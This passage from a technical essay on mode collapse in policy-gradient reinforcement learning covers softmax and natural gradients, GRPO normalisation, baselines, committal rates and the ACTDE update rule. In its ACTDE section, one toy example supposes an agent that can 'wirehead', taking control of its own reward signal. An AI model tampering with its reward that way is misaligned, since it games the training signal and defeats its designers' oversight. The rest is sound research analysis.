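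(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)).

That factor is 4 in their example and 4.5 in the one above. It grows as the top two rewards get closer, so the agent stays trapped longer when the better choice would add less reward.

Mei and Osband's remedy, Delightful Policy Gradient, weakens the contribution of rare outcomes with negative advantages, and it escapes far sooner from the same bad start. But it does not prevent collapse between equally rewarded outcomes. With right-or-wrong rewards, its limiting form drops the failures, which multiplies the whole exact gradient by 1 − J, so the policy would follow the same path as before, only more slowly.

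### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that the outcome with the largest initial product pᵢaᵢ will become dominant, that its ratio to every other outcome will grow exponentially, and that the process cannot be reversed.

Their equation is correct. Their prediction about the winner is also correct for equal rewards, because the initial leader never loses its lead under exact updates. But their prediction of exponential growth assumes that the log-ratio's growth rate does not shrink, and for equal rewards it shrinks with 1 − J. A policy that starts close to an even split can also stay close to it for a very long time. If the split starts at 50.1/49.9 and there is one way to fail, the odds of success have to improve about a millionfold before the split reaches 60/40.

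The prediction fails when rewards are unequal. In the last example, the worse outcome starts with a product forty times larger, but the better outcome still wins. Mei and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that exact softmax updates with a suitable learning rate bring the expected reward to its maximum from any starting policy. The shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is now the lowest probability the best outcome ever reaches.

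With c around 0.0003, the bound is roughly ten million divided by the number of updates, so the guarantee is useful only after a very long run. A training run of ordinary length could still look exactly as Sinha and colleagues describe. Starting from a uniform policy is much safer, because the probability of the best outcome then only increases. For problems with several states, the proof also requires training episodes to start in every state with positive probability. The corridor doesn't meet that condition, because every episode starts on square 0.

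The theorem also does not guarantee that a policy will keep producing both of two equally good outcomes. When several outcomes tie for best, the proof covers only their total probability, however unevenly the policy divides it among them.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse occurs whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm. But an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy random, does make a difference. Mei and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength τ, the optimal policy is a softmax of the rewards divided by τ, so actions with equal rewards get equal probabilities. They also show that exact updates converge to this policy. The bonus changes the objective, and Sinha and colleagues limit their theorem to expected return, so the theorem does not cover this case.

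The paper's abstract also describes a different law from its theorem. According to the abstract, the log-ratio evolves linearly in the difference between two rewards, so equal rewards would produce no drift. The theorem weights each advantage by the outcome's current probability, which makes ties unstable.

### The natural gradient removes the factor

The law in the abstract does hold for the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step is measured by how much it changes the logits, whereas a natural gradient step is measured by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Raising the logit of a very rare outcome barely changes the probabilities, so the natural gradient allows a much bigger change to that logit. For a softmax policy, this correction cancels the factor pᵢ exactly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives the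 resulting update, which adds to each logit the learning rate times that outcome's reward.

Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities grows at rate rᵢ − rⱼ. When the rewards are equal, both logits rise by the same amount and the ratio stays constant. For example, if two equally rewarded outcomes start at probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and an unrewarded one starts at 0.5, the policy moves towards certain success while keeping a 60/40 split between the first two. A 95/5 split would likewise stay 95/5, so the natural gradient doesn't correct an existing imbalance, but it doesn't worsen it either.

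It also removes the long plateau. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the best outcome starts 49 times less likely than the other. The log of their probability ratio rises at a constant rate of 0.1, so the two become equally likely at time (ln 49)/0.1, or about 39, instead of 35,000.

The feedback towards frequent outcomes therefore comes from following the ordinary gradient of a softmax policy, not from expected return alone. Mei, Dai and colleagues describe the natural gradient as the prototype for widely used methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). However, it behaves well here only when the agent knows every outcome's reward at each step. An agent that estimates the natural gradient from its own samples can commit permanently to an inferior outcome.

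### What GRPO changes

Many language models learn from checkable answers through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with exact expectations, the resulting update is the ordinary gradient for that prompt divided by the standard deviation of its reward, √(J(1 − J)), where J is the expected reward on that prompt.

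Every correct answer then has an advantage of √((1 − J)/J), as *SPPO* (2026) also derives, compared with 1 − J in the ordinary update. The drift between two correct answers fades roughly as √(1 − J), so at 99% success it is about ten times as fast as it would be without the division.

Groups are small in practice, which reduces the difference. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the update for a group of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Its strength is the standard deviation of the rewards in that group, or the variance if the division is left out. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, the update is zero. With eight answers and 99% success, about 92% of groups are entirely correct and produce no update. Applying their formula to two correct answers with a 60/40 split gives these average growth rates for the log-ratio.

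| Success rate | Ordinary gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| 99% | 0.0020 | 0.020 | 0.0052 |

At 99% success, then, the division speeds up the drift by a factor of about 2.6 in groups of eight, and not by ten.

Lochab and colleagues describe the same feedback in a theorem they call compounding divergence. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, they give the expected change in the log-ratio per update as

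η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, K the number of sampled answers and A⁺ the advantage that all correct answers share. They conclude that the drift gets stronger as the gap widens, so that the collapse accelerates. In their small test model, which has three correct outputs, the log-ratio did keep growing and nearly all the probability ended up on the output that was most likely at the start.

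But their argument holds A⁺ fixed while the gap grows, and A⁺ falls from 1 at 50% success to 0.1 at 99%. In the earlier example with one way to fail, the drift under GRPO with very large groups would start at 0.100, rise to 0.115 at 90% success, as the theorem predicts, and then fall to 0.065 at 99%, so the collapse would continue throughout but eventually slow down.

For a single prompt, the exact division multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which changes how fast the policy learns but not the route it takes. With one way to fail, A's share at 99% success is still 83%, but the policy gets there sooner. Late in training, near a 60/40 split, the ratio grows as about t^0.26, twice the earlier exponent.

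When a model trains on many prompts at once, each prompt has its own standard deviation, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never solves. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. On prompts it already solves almost every time, the model therefore keeps moving towards a single answer for longer, while it is still learning the rest.

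There are still good reasons to keep the division. Ge and colleagues prove that it can speed up learning by adapting the step size to each prompt. In their experiments, it improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not detectably for one with 7 billion. Their proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, so it does not cover cases in which a policy has several modes to lose.

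## How chance in the first samples picks the winner

The exact updates described so far use the reward of every outcome at every step. A real agent learns only from the outcomes it samples, and it samples them from the policy it is training. Chance in the first few samples therefore affects which data the agent collects next.

In the corridor with three-step episodes, an untrained agent is equally likely to reach either end first. Suppose it treats each of the eight possible paths as one choice and subtracts no baseline, so failed episodes, which earn 0, change nothing. If the first success comes at the left end, an ordinary policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 makes the left path 1.1 times as likely as the right one. A natural-gradient update makes it 2.2 times as likely, because an agent that estimates the natural gradient from a single sample has to divide the reward by the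 probability of that sample, here 1/8. Dividing makes the average over many samples correct but makes each update much larger.

### A low baseline reinforces almost anything

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study this effect in a two-armed bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent chooses between two actions, or arms. The better arm always earns 1 and the worse arm always earns 0. Let p be the probability of choosing the better arm, θ the gap between the two logits, α the step size and b the baseline. A sampled natural-gradient update changes θ by

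α(1 − b)/p after the better arm, and by αb/(1 − p) after the worse arm.

The agent samples these two cases with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average change is α(1 − b) + αb = α. The baseline cancels out of the average, but it determines the direction of each update.

With b = 0.5, choosing the worse arm gives an advantage of −0.5, which makes that arm less likely. Sampling either arm then moves the policy towards the better one. With b = −1, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so choosing the worse arm makes the agent more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. They ran the bandit with b = −1 for 200 steps, 100 times at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

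Few people would choose a baseline of −1 for rewards of 0 and 1, but an agent with no baseline has the same problem whenever all its rewards are positive. If two actions earn 0.9 and 1, the agent reinforces whichever one it happens to try.

### How a run can stay wrong forever

Suppose the bandit starts at 50/50 with b = −1 and α = 0.5, and the agent happens to choose the worse arm first. The probability of choosing it again rises to 73%. After a second such choice it is 84%, then 91%, then 94%. The probability that the agent never tries the better arm at all is the product of this endless list:

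0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.94 × … ≈ 0.24.

The product stays above zero because its factors approach 1 quickly. A product of terms 1 − x₁, 1 − x₂ and so on stays above zero when the x's have a finite sum. Here x is the probability of trying the better arm. Each choice of the worse arm lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, so x shrinks exponentially and the sum is finite. Chung and colleagues use this argument to prove that lock-in has positive probability for every fixed negative baseline, fixed step size and starting policy.

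The step size still matters. Setting α = 0.1 lowers the probability of never trying the better arm from 24% to about 0.2%. Neither figure is the full failure rate, because other runs may try the better arm and later lock onto the worse one.

The average over many runs hides these failures. The mean of θ keeps rising by α per step, which looks like steady progress towards the better arm, even though some runs will never choose that arm again.

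### Why lower variance can make things worse

Researchers usually use a baseline to reduce variance, meaning the scatter of sampled updates around their average. Chung and colleagues show that minimizing variance is not always the best choice. In a bandit with three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they prove that natural-gradient training with the minimum-variance baseline can settle on a suboptimal policy with positive probability. A particular baseline with higher variance leads to the best arm with probability 1.

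For this update, the minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards in which each arm's weight is 1 divided by its probability, so the rarest arm counts most. Suppose the policy chooses the three arms with probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02. The worthless third arm pulls the baseline down to about 0.18, so each sample of the second arm has an advantage of 0.52 and makes that arm more likely. If the baseline were instead the expected reward under the same policy, 0.716, the second arm's advantage would be slightly negative.

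A baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees success, because sampling the best arm then makes it more likely to be chosen again, while sampling either of the others makes that arm less likely. An agent would need to know the two highest rewards in advance to set such a baseline, so this explains the failure more than it offers a practical remedy.

Chung and colleagues also tested baselines in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by equal amounts, which gives equal variance. With natural-gradient updates, the lower baselines made the policy lose entropy faster and often left it on a worse route. At the lowest setting, the agent settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. With the ordinary gradient, shifts of the same size made little difference.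 When they scaled the shifts to the size of the action values, higher baselines kept more entropy but lowered the returns.

### The committal rate

In their 2021 paper on stochasticity, Mei and colleagues turn this idea into a measurable property of an update rule. They ask what would happen if the agent sampled the same action a at every step. Its probability π(a) would usually approach 1. The committal rate is the largest exponent k for which the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, where t is the number of updates. (Strictly, it is the supremum of such exponents, which can be infinite.)

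The sampled natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive. Each sample of an action a raises its logit by at least a fixed amount, so the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. Its update contains the factor 1 − π(a), so the steps get smaller as the policy becomes more certain, and the probability of the other actions shrinks only like 1/t.

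A committal rate of 1 is the borderline. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the probability of choosing the same action forever is zero, and the agent must eventually try something else. With any rate above 1, the corresponding sum is finite and permanent lock-in becomes possible. Mei and colleagues prove that a committal rate of at most 1 on every suboptimal action is necessary for reaching the best policy with probability 1. The condition isn't sufficient, because a method that never changes its policy meets it with a rate of 0 but never learns.

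With exact gradients, the natural gradient is much faster than the ordinary softmax gradient, but their results reverse this ranking for sampled updates. With sampled updates and no baseline, the natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst one. The ordinary softmax gradient converges in probability to the best action, so the chance of being more than any given distance from the optimum goes to zero.

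Mei and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off. A method cannot both be certain to reach the best policy and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions:

- The method commits to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action, so it has no outside information about which is which.
- Sampling the best action every time leaves that action at least as probable as any other history of the same length would.

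An agent with a baseline between the two highest rewards escapes the trade-off because it violates the first condition.

The trade-off is one explanation for why reinforcement-learning results vary so much between random seeds. It also supports training several times and keeping the best run. If each run has an independent 22% chance of failing, three runs will all fail only about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues apply this explanation to PPO because PPO derives from the natural gradient. Their extension to PPO is less certain than the theorem, since PPO also limits the size of its updates and normally uses a baseline.

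The main analysis covers a single state and assumes that the agent observes each reward without noise. One state is enough to show that a method can fail, but extending the positive results took more work. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the ordinary softmax gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 despite noisy rewards, given a small enough constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the learning rate, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result, under further assumptions, to policies that compute their logits from a limited set of features. All of these results guarantee only the eventual outcome, which can take a very long time to reach.

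### A value baseline slows the commitment

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the value baseline, which is the expected reward under the current policy, makes the sampled natural gradient method converge to the best policy with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t. The proof covers noisy rewards if the learning rate shrinks appropriately, and it extends to problems with several states if training can start in any of them.

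When a policy chooses one action almost every time, its expected reward nearly equals that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and sampling it again changes the policy little. Over a long streak of the same action, that action's logit grows only logarithmically in t, and the committal rate falls from infinity to 1. The agent therefore keeps trying the alternatives. If it samples a better one often enough, the expected reward rises above the dominant action's reward, and further samples of the dominant action make that action less likely.

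The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so variance reduction can't explain the improvement.

Recovery can still be very slow. One simulation in the paper had 20 actions. The best action earned 0.97 on average, but the policy started with a 0.88 probability of choosing a runner-up that averaged 0.95. Noise put individual rewards roughly 3 above or below their mean. The policy's average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best action. The simulation used the true expected reward as the baseline, which a real agent would have to estimate.

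### When the rewards are equal

A value baseline protects the agent from settling on a worse action, but not from dropping an equally good one, because both successes have the same advantage. If the agent has sampled one action more often by chance, the rewards don't correct the imbalance.

Lochab and colleagues show this in the small test model mentioned earlier, which has 20 possible outputs. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds for each starting policy. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, a single one came to dominate in each run. The first output won three times and the other two won once each. Five runs are too few to estimate each output's chance of winning, but they show that the same starting policy can lead to different winners.

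The collapse begins with random drift. Suppose a group contains eight correct answers from two equally likely modes. The answers split evenly only 27% of the time, so most groups contain more answers from one mode than the other. The expected drift described earlier then amplifies whichever mode is ahead.

Chance matters most at the start because the random change in each update is larger than the expected change but adds up more slowly. Suppose mode A has a probability of 26%, mode B has 24%, and the rest are failures. With the ordinary gradient and groups of 16, the expected change in the log-ratio per update is 0.01 times the learning rate, while the typical random change is about 0.09 times the learning rate. The random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, whereas the expected changes all favour A. If the split stayed near 26/24,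 the two totals would be about equal after 80 updates, and the expected changes would dominate afterwards.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, argue that random drift can cause collapse even without amplification. In their idealised version of GRPO, exact updates keep the ratios between correct solutions constant, as the natural gradient does, but sampling noise moves the ratios at random. They describe this noise with a Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, in which one of several equally fit gene variants in a finite population eventually replaces the others by chance.

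Under pure random drift, a mode's average share never changes, so its chance of taking over equals its starting share. With amplification, an early leader wins more often than that. Lochab and colleagues also tried starting ratios of 1.5:1.2:1 and 4:2:1 among the correct outputs, and the leader won all five runs with each ratio. Under pure drift, the probability of five wins in five runs would be about 1% for the first ratio and 6% for the second. Amplification therefore fits their test model better, but the balance between drift and amplification may be different in a large language model.

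Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which a person repeatedly draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour. In both cases, chance early draws make the same outcome more likely later. But a standard urn usually settles on a random mixture of colours, because each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills. A policy has no growing stock of old samples to steady it, so probability can keep shifting between modes until one has nearly all of it.

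### How a rare mode disappears

A mode with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ chance of appearing at least once in a group of K samples. This gives the following chances.

| Probability of the mode | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |

Lochab and colleagues describe a sampling threshold at around 1/K. A mode whose probability is far below this threshold is missing from almost every group, so it almost never receives direct reinforcement. It becomes rarer relative to the other correct modes because they are reinforced directly.

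A missing mode's own probability can sometimes rise, although they conclude that it can only fall. If a group shows one common way of failing and a few successes, the update lowers the logit of the failure. The probability this frees is shared among all other outcomes, including a correct mode that the group didn't contain. That mode can therefore gain probability even as it becomes less likely relative to the successes in the group. Once failures are rare, there is little probability left to free, and any further growth of the dominant mode makes the other modes less likely.

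A mode that has become rare is unlikely to recover. With groups of 16, a mode with a probability of 0.1% appears in one group out of 63 on average, and a mode at one in a million appears in one out of 62,500. Even when it appears, it may not be reinforced, because at 99% success, 85% of groups are entirely correct and produce no update. In a group with both correct and incorrect samples, each correct sample of the rare mode gets the same advantage as one of the dominant mode, which usually has many more samples. A rediscovered mode with a higher reward would gain on the dominant one, but an equal reward does not help it catch up.

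A lost mode can in principle return, because softmax probabilities never reach zero, but in practice training ends long before a very rare mode is likely to do so. In their language-model experiments, Lochab and colleagues made two passes over the training problems and sampled eight answers per problem each time. A mode that stayed at 1% probability would have had only a 15% chance of appearing even once in those 16 answers. The model could still learn a similar method from other problems, which isn't possible in the test model with separate logits.

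### Larger groups, smaller steps and off-policy sampling

Larger groups reduce the random imbalance between modes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the random fluctuations in GRPO shrink with the square root of the group size, so a group four times as large halves them. A larger group is also more likely to include a rare mode.

But a moderate increase can do harm, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show. The harmful case is a group that contains both right and wrong answers, and therefore changes the policy, but contains no example of the rare mode. If μ is the success rate, τ the probability of the rare mode and N the group size, this happens with probability

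(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance of missing the rare mode. The other two remove the groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong. For a success rate of 90% and a rare mode at 1%, the formula gives these values.

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare mode |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 32 | 70% |
| 128 | 28% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

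Very small groups rarely miss the mode in this sense because they rarely change the policy at all. The figures are also per update. With 128 answers in total, groups of 2 would produce about 11 updates that miss the mode, groups of 16 about 6, and a single group of 128 only 0.3. So the rise in the table reflects more learning per group, and larger groups still look better for the same total number of answers.

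Plyusov and colleagues also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. Total success increased at every group size, but it was concentrated on the fewest actions at intermediate sizes. With small groups, the policy kept more of the original correct actions because it learned slowly. With groups of 131,072, it kept almost all of them and still learned quickly, but sampling that many answers per prompt from a language model would take too much compute.

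Smaller steps limit the effect of any single chance sample. The fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate, and they have more time to cancel out over a longer run. However, training takes longer, and smaller steps don't remove the expected drift once the split is uneven.

Off-policy sampling addresses the cause more directly by letting a separate policy choose the data. For example, an agent with three arms could follow its current policy half the time and choose uniformly at random otherwise, so every arm has at least a 1/6 chance of being sampled. The agent then divides each update by the probability with which it sampled the action, which keeps the average update correct. Chung and colleagues prove that natural-gradient training with such data converges in probability to the best arm for any bounded baseline, if one arm is uniquely best. The minimum sampling probability may fall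 during training, but it has to fall more slowly than 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps.

Random choice works with three arms, but a language model can produce so many texts that random choice would almost never find a correct answer. The separate policy would need some way to favour plausible alternatives. When modes are equally good, off-policy sampling keeps the rare ones in the data and prevents them from disappearing unnoticed. But the correction restores the ordinary average update, which, with the ordinary softmax gradient, still favours the mode that is already more frequent.

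## Is the advantage formula to blame?

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023), Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute mode collapse to the way policy-gradient methods calculate the advantage. They argue that the usual formula lets one kind of rewarded event reinforce a behaviour without limit, even after the agent has learned that behaviour's value.

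### The wedding and party example

A language model has written "We had a" and chooses between two next words. "Wedding" earns 1, "party" earns 0.5, and the episode ends. The usual advantage is

r + γv(s′) − v(s),

where v is the estimated value of a state under the current policy. Nothing follows the chosen word here, so the advantage is the reward minus v.

The model starts at 50/50 with v = 0. After each episode, Turner and Einhorn add the advantage to the logit of the chosen word. They also update v with a learning rate of 1, so v becomes the reward just received.

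| Episode | Word | Advantage | New v | Wedding logit | Party logit | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 88% |

Repeating a word changes nothing, but every switch widens the gap between the logits by 0.5. A switch to "party" lowers that word's logit and pulls v down, so the next "wedding" again looks better than expected. Because "party" always has some probability, the switches never stop and the gap grows without bound.

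The gap grows more slowly over time because "party" becomes rare. If the first word is "wedding", the gap takes about 13,000 episodes on average to reach 10, and "party" then has a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

"Wedding" is the better word, so a standard analysis would count this as success. Turner and Einhorn object that a reward should give a finite amount of feedback about a behaviour. They also worry that training could steer the model away from larger rewards it hasn't found yet. Suppose "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would earn 2. Each time the model tries "party" and gets only 0.5, it may become less likely to start the sentence that leads to the larger reward.

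### Subtracting the estimate for the chosen action

Their replacement, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), changes only the last term of the formula:

r + γv(s′) − q(s, a).

Here q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action the agent took. The agent now compares each reward with this estimate instead of with the reward it expected on average.

Both estimates start at zero. The first "wedding" has an error of 1, which raises its logit and estimate to 1. The first "party" has an error of 0.5, which raises its logit and estimate to 0.5. After that, every error is zero, so the probability of "wedding" stays at e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5), or about 62%, and the probability of "party" stays at about 38%.

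Each error changes the logit by its full amount and changes q by α times that amount, where α is the learning rate for q. So if q starts at zero, the total added to the logit is always q/α. When α = 1 and the q estimates are accurate, the final logits are the starting logits plus the rewards.

The final mixture therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the rewards. With α = 0.1, the same two words end up 5 logits apart, and "wedding" gets 99.3%. The starting estimates also matter, because if q already equals the true reward for each word, every error is zero from the start and the policy learns nothing.

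A policy with finite logits can also be practically indistinguishable from a collapsed one. Turner and Einhorn consider an agent that can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or "wirehead", meaning take control of its own reward signal, for 100. Their formula adds the reward difference of 90 to the logit gap, so if pizza starts at 1%, its final probability is about 1 in 10⁴¹, not the 0.02% they report.

### What happens to equally good behaviours

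The wedding example has one best answer, but the same rule can preserve the balance between equally rewarded answers. In the earlier example, the two successes had probabilities of 30% and 20%, and failure had 50%. ACTDE with α = 1 adds 1 to both success logits, so the policy ends at about 44% and 29% for the successes and 27% for failure. The successes keep their 60/40 split, but the agent still fails 27% of the time.

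Larger rewards reduce the failures. If each success earned 4.6, the final success rate would be 99% and the split would still be 60/40. The ordinary exact gradient had moved the split to at least 83/17 by the time it reached that success rate. ACTDE can therefore bring a tabular policy to a high success rate without collapsing it, provided someone chooses the reward scale well.

Turner and Einhorn left open whether logits could still grow without limit in tasks with several steps. In the tabular case, they can't as long as the same error updates both the policy and q, because the total added to each logit remains q/α and discounted values are bounded.

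In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and equal starting logits, ACTDE settles on a policy that reaches each end half the time. But it turns back about 40% of the time when it is one step from a reward, and takes seven steps on average to finish, compared with nine for a random walk and three for a direct walk. With rewards ten times as large, the average falls to about 3.5 steps and the even split remains.

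### The prisoner's dilemma test

Einhorn tested the rule on a small three-layer transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model saw the history of moves and played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward was 2 for defecting after cooperation, 0.5 for cooperating after cooperation, −0.74 for defecting after defection and −1.76 for cooperating after defection.

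Alternating between the two moves gives the highest discounted return from either starting move. After a cooperative move, for example, alternating returns about 1.49, compared with 1.26 for defecting from then on and 1.00 for continuing to cooperate.

PPO learned to alternate almost immediately, with nearly identical results between runs. Under ACTDE, the average probability of alternating across ten trials rose above 90% and then declined to roughly 70% over 10,000 epochs, as the model moved back towards a mixture.

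A softmax over the average returns would give alternation a probability of about 42%, and permanent cooperation and permanent defection about 29% each. The runs were inconsistent and did not clearly settle on these probabilities. A trial with different rewards made Turner and Einhorn suspect that the policy was slowly moving towards uniform choice. That would be a serious flaw, because a uniform policy does not depend on the rewards.

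The results also changed with implementation details, including whether Einhorn "whitened" the errors by rescaling each batch to a standard deviation of 1. The rule is meant to make updates fade as q becomes accurate, but whitening prevents this by enlarging even tiny errors. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could cause a similar problem.

The experiment shows that a neural network trained this way can keep a mixed strategy, but not that it keeps several equally good strategies, because alternation was the single best one. PPO's collapse in this case was a correct solution.

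No published work appears to test ACTDE on a large language model. Einhorn wrote code that ran with models of up to 20 billion parameters, but the models failed to learn the intended text-adventure game, so the comparison with PPO never took place. Turner came to think that reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than was assumed in the original argument.

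### Does the swinging estimate cause the collapse?

In the comments on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, one reader objected that the advantage itself doesn't oscillate. The agent's estimate of v oscillates because its learning rate is fixed, a familiar textbook problem, and the reader argued that this does not cause mode collapse. The authors replied that ACTDE converges even with a fixed learning rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in their example.

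That reply doesn't isolate the cause, because ACTDE removes both the swing and the comparison between the two words. A better test removes only the swing.

Let p be the probability of "wedding", and suppose the policy changes slowly. The model switches from "wedding" to "party" on a fraction p(1 − p) of its steps, and switches back equally often. Each switch adds 0.5 to the gap, so the gap grows by p(1 − p) per step on average.

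Now replace the swinging estimate with the true expected reward, 0.5 + 0.5p. The advantage of "wedding" becomes 0.5(1 − p) and that of "party" becomes −0.5p. The average growth of the gap is

p × 0.5(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.5p = p(1 − p),

exactly as before. The swing makes individual updates noisier, but the preference for "wedding" grows at the same average rate without it.

The exact gradient, which uses no sampling or value estimate, gives the same result. Starting from 50/50 with a learning rate of 1, it brings the gap between the logits to 10 after about 22,000 updates, and the gap keeps growing. This agrees with the proof by Mei and colleagues that exact softmax updates bring the expected reward to its maximum, because a softmax policy can only approach certainty by moving its logits ever further apart.

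The reader was therefore right that the oscillation is not to blame, but a decaying learning rate would not stop the growth either, although a footnote in the post suggests it probably would. With a learning rate of 1/n, v is the average of all n rewards so far. After a single "party", that average stays at least 0.5/n below 1. Each later "wedding" therefore gets a positive advantage, and these advantages add up to infinity.

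### Is exploration the deeper problem?

The reader who objected to the oscillation argument also thought poor exploration deserved more of the blame and PPO less. The reader pointed to a classic condition called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", under which an agent never stops trying every action but eventually chooses the best one almost always.

The wedding example meets that condition, because the model samples "party" infinitely often and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. As Sinha and colleagues also argue, perfect exploration does not remove the pressure towards one outcome. Lack of exploration cannot explain why the gap between two words keeps growing when the agent has already observed both rewards.

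The advantage formula does affect whether the model discovers the sentence about Chuck-E-Cheese. During the 13,000 episodes in which the gap grows to 10, the model produces "party" about nine times. If one "party" in a hundred continued with "at Chuck-E-Cheese", the chance of finding the larger reward in that time would be about 9%. Under ACTDE, the model would produce "party" in 38% of episodes and would almost certainly find the larger reward.

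Turner and Einhorn are therefore right that the ordinary update can discourage useful exploration, but removing the value baseline would not solve this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that, for the sampled natural gradient, an accurate value baseline makes updates less aggressive and keeps the best action's probability from approaching zero. Here, the update limits exploration by repeatedly comparing "party" with a policy that mostly earns more.

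### Should a policy become greedy?

The same reader pointed out that an agent should be nearly greedy once it knows with confidence what is best. An agent that always uses softmax to choose between ice cream and a slap in the face will keep getting slapped some of the time. In the wedding example, ACTDE earns about 0.19 less reward per episode than an agent that always chooses "wedding", and this gap never shrinks.

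Another reader gave the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a worker. Starting from equal logits, ACTDE with α = 1 would choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices, and a busy robot could make that many in a week.

The authors replied that reward shapes the decision-making processes inside the network rather than indicating what is best, and that a good line of reasoning doesn't need infinite reinforcement. This is a reasonable argument for limiting updates when the reward is an imperfect guide, but it doesn't answer the warehouse objection, because a designer who is sure that an action is dangerous has no reason to preserve it.

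### Earlier baselines that depended on the action

ACTDE also breaks the standard rule that a baseline should be independent of the sampled response, given the prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic (2026)* explains that subtracting an independent baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. A baseline that depends on the response can bias the gradient and lead to a suboptimal policy.

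*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) shows that an action-dependent baseline is unbiased only if the agent adds back the gradient of the baseline's expected value under the policy. When the baseline equals the true action value, the sampled part averages to zero and this correction is the entire policy gradient. ACTDE omits the correction, so learning stops once q is accurate.

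One commenter compared ACTDE with an earlier method, *Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016). *Q-Prop* subtracts an approximate action value to reduce the noise in the updates, and includes the correction to keep the objective unchanged. The paper reports that the method needed less experience than trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

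Tucker and colleagues found that the published code divided the sampled part by its standard deviation but did not divide the correction. This mismatch introduced a bias that caused the gains. On two simulated walking tasks, the original code outperformed TRPO, while a corrected version performed about the same.

This history shows that a small difference in normalisation can account for an apparent improvement. That is relevant to ACTDE because its only neural-network results were sensitive to such details. The history doesn't refute ACTDE, which is deliberately biased and isn't meant to reduce noise.

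### Collapse without a value estimate

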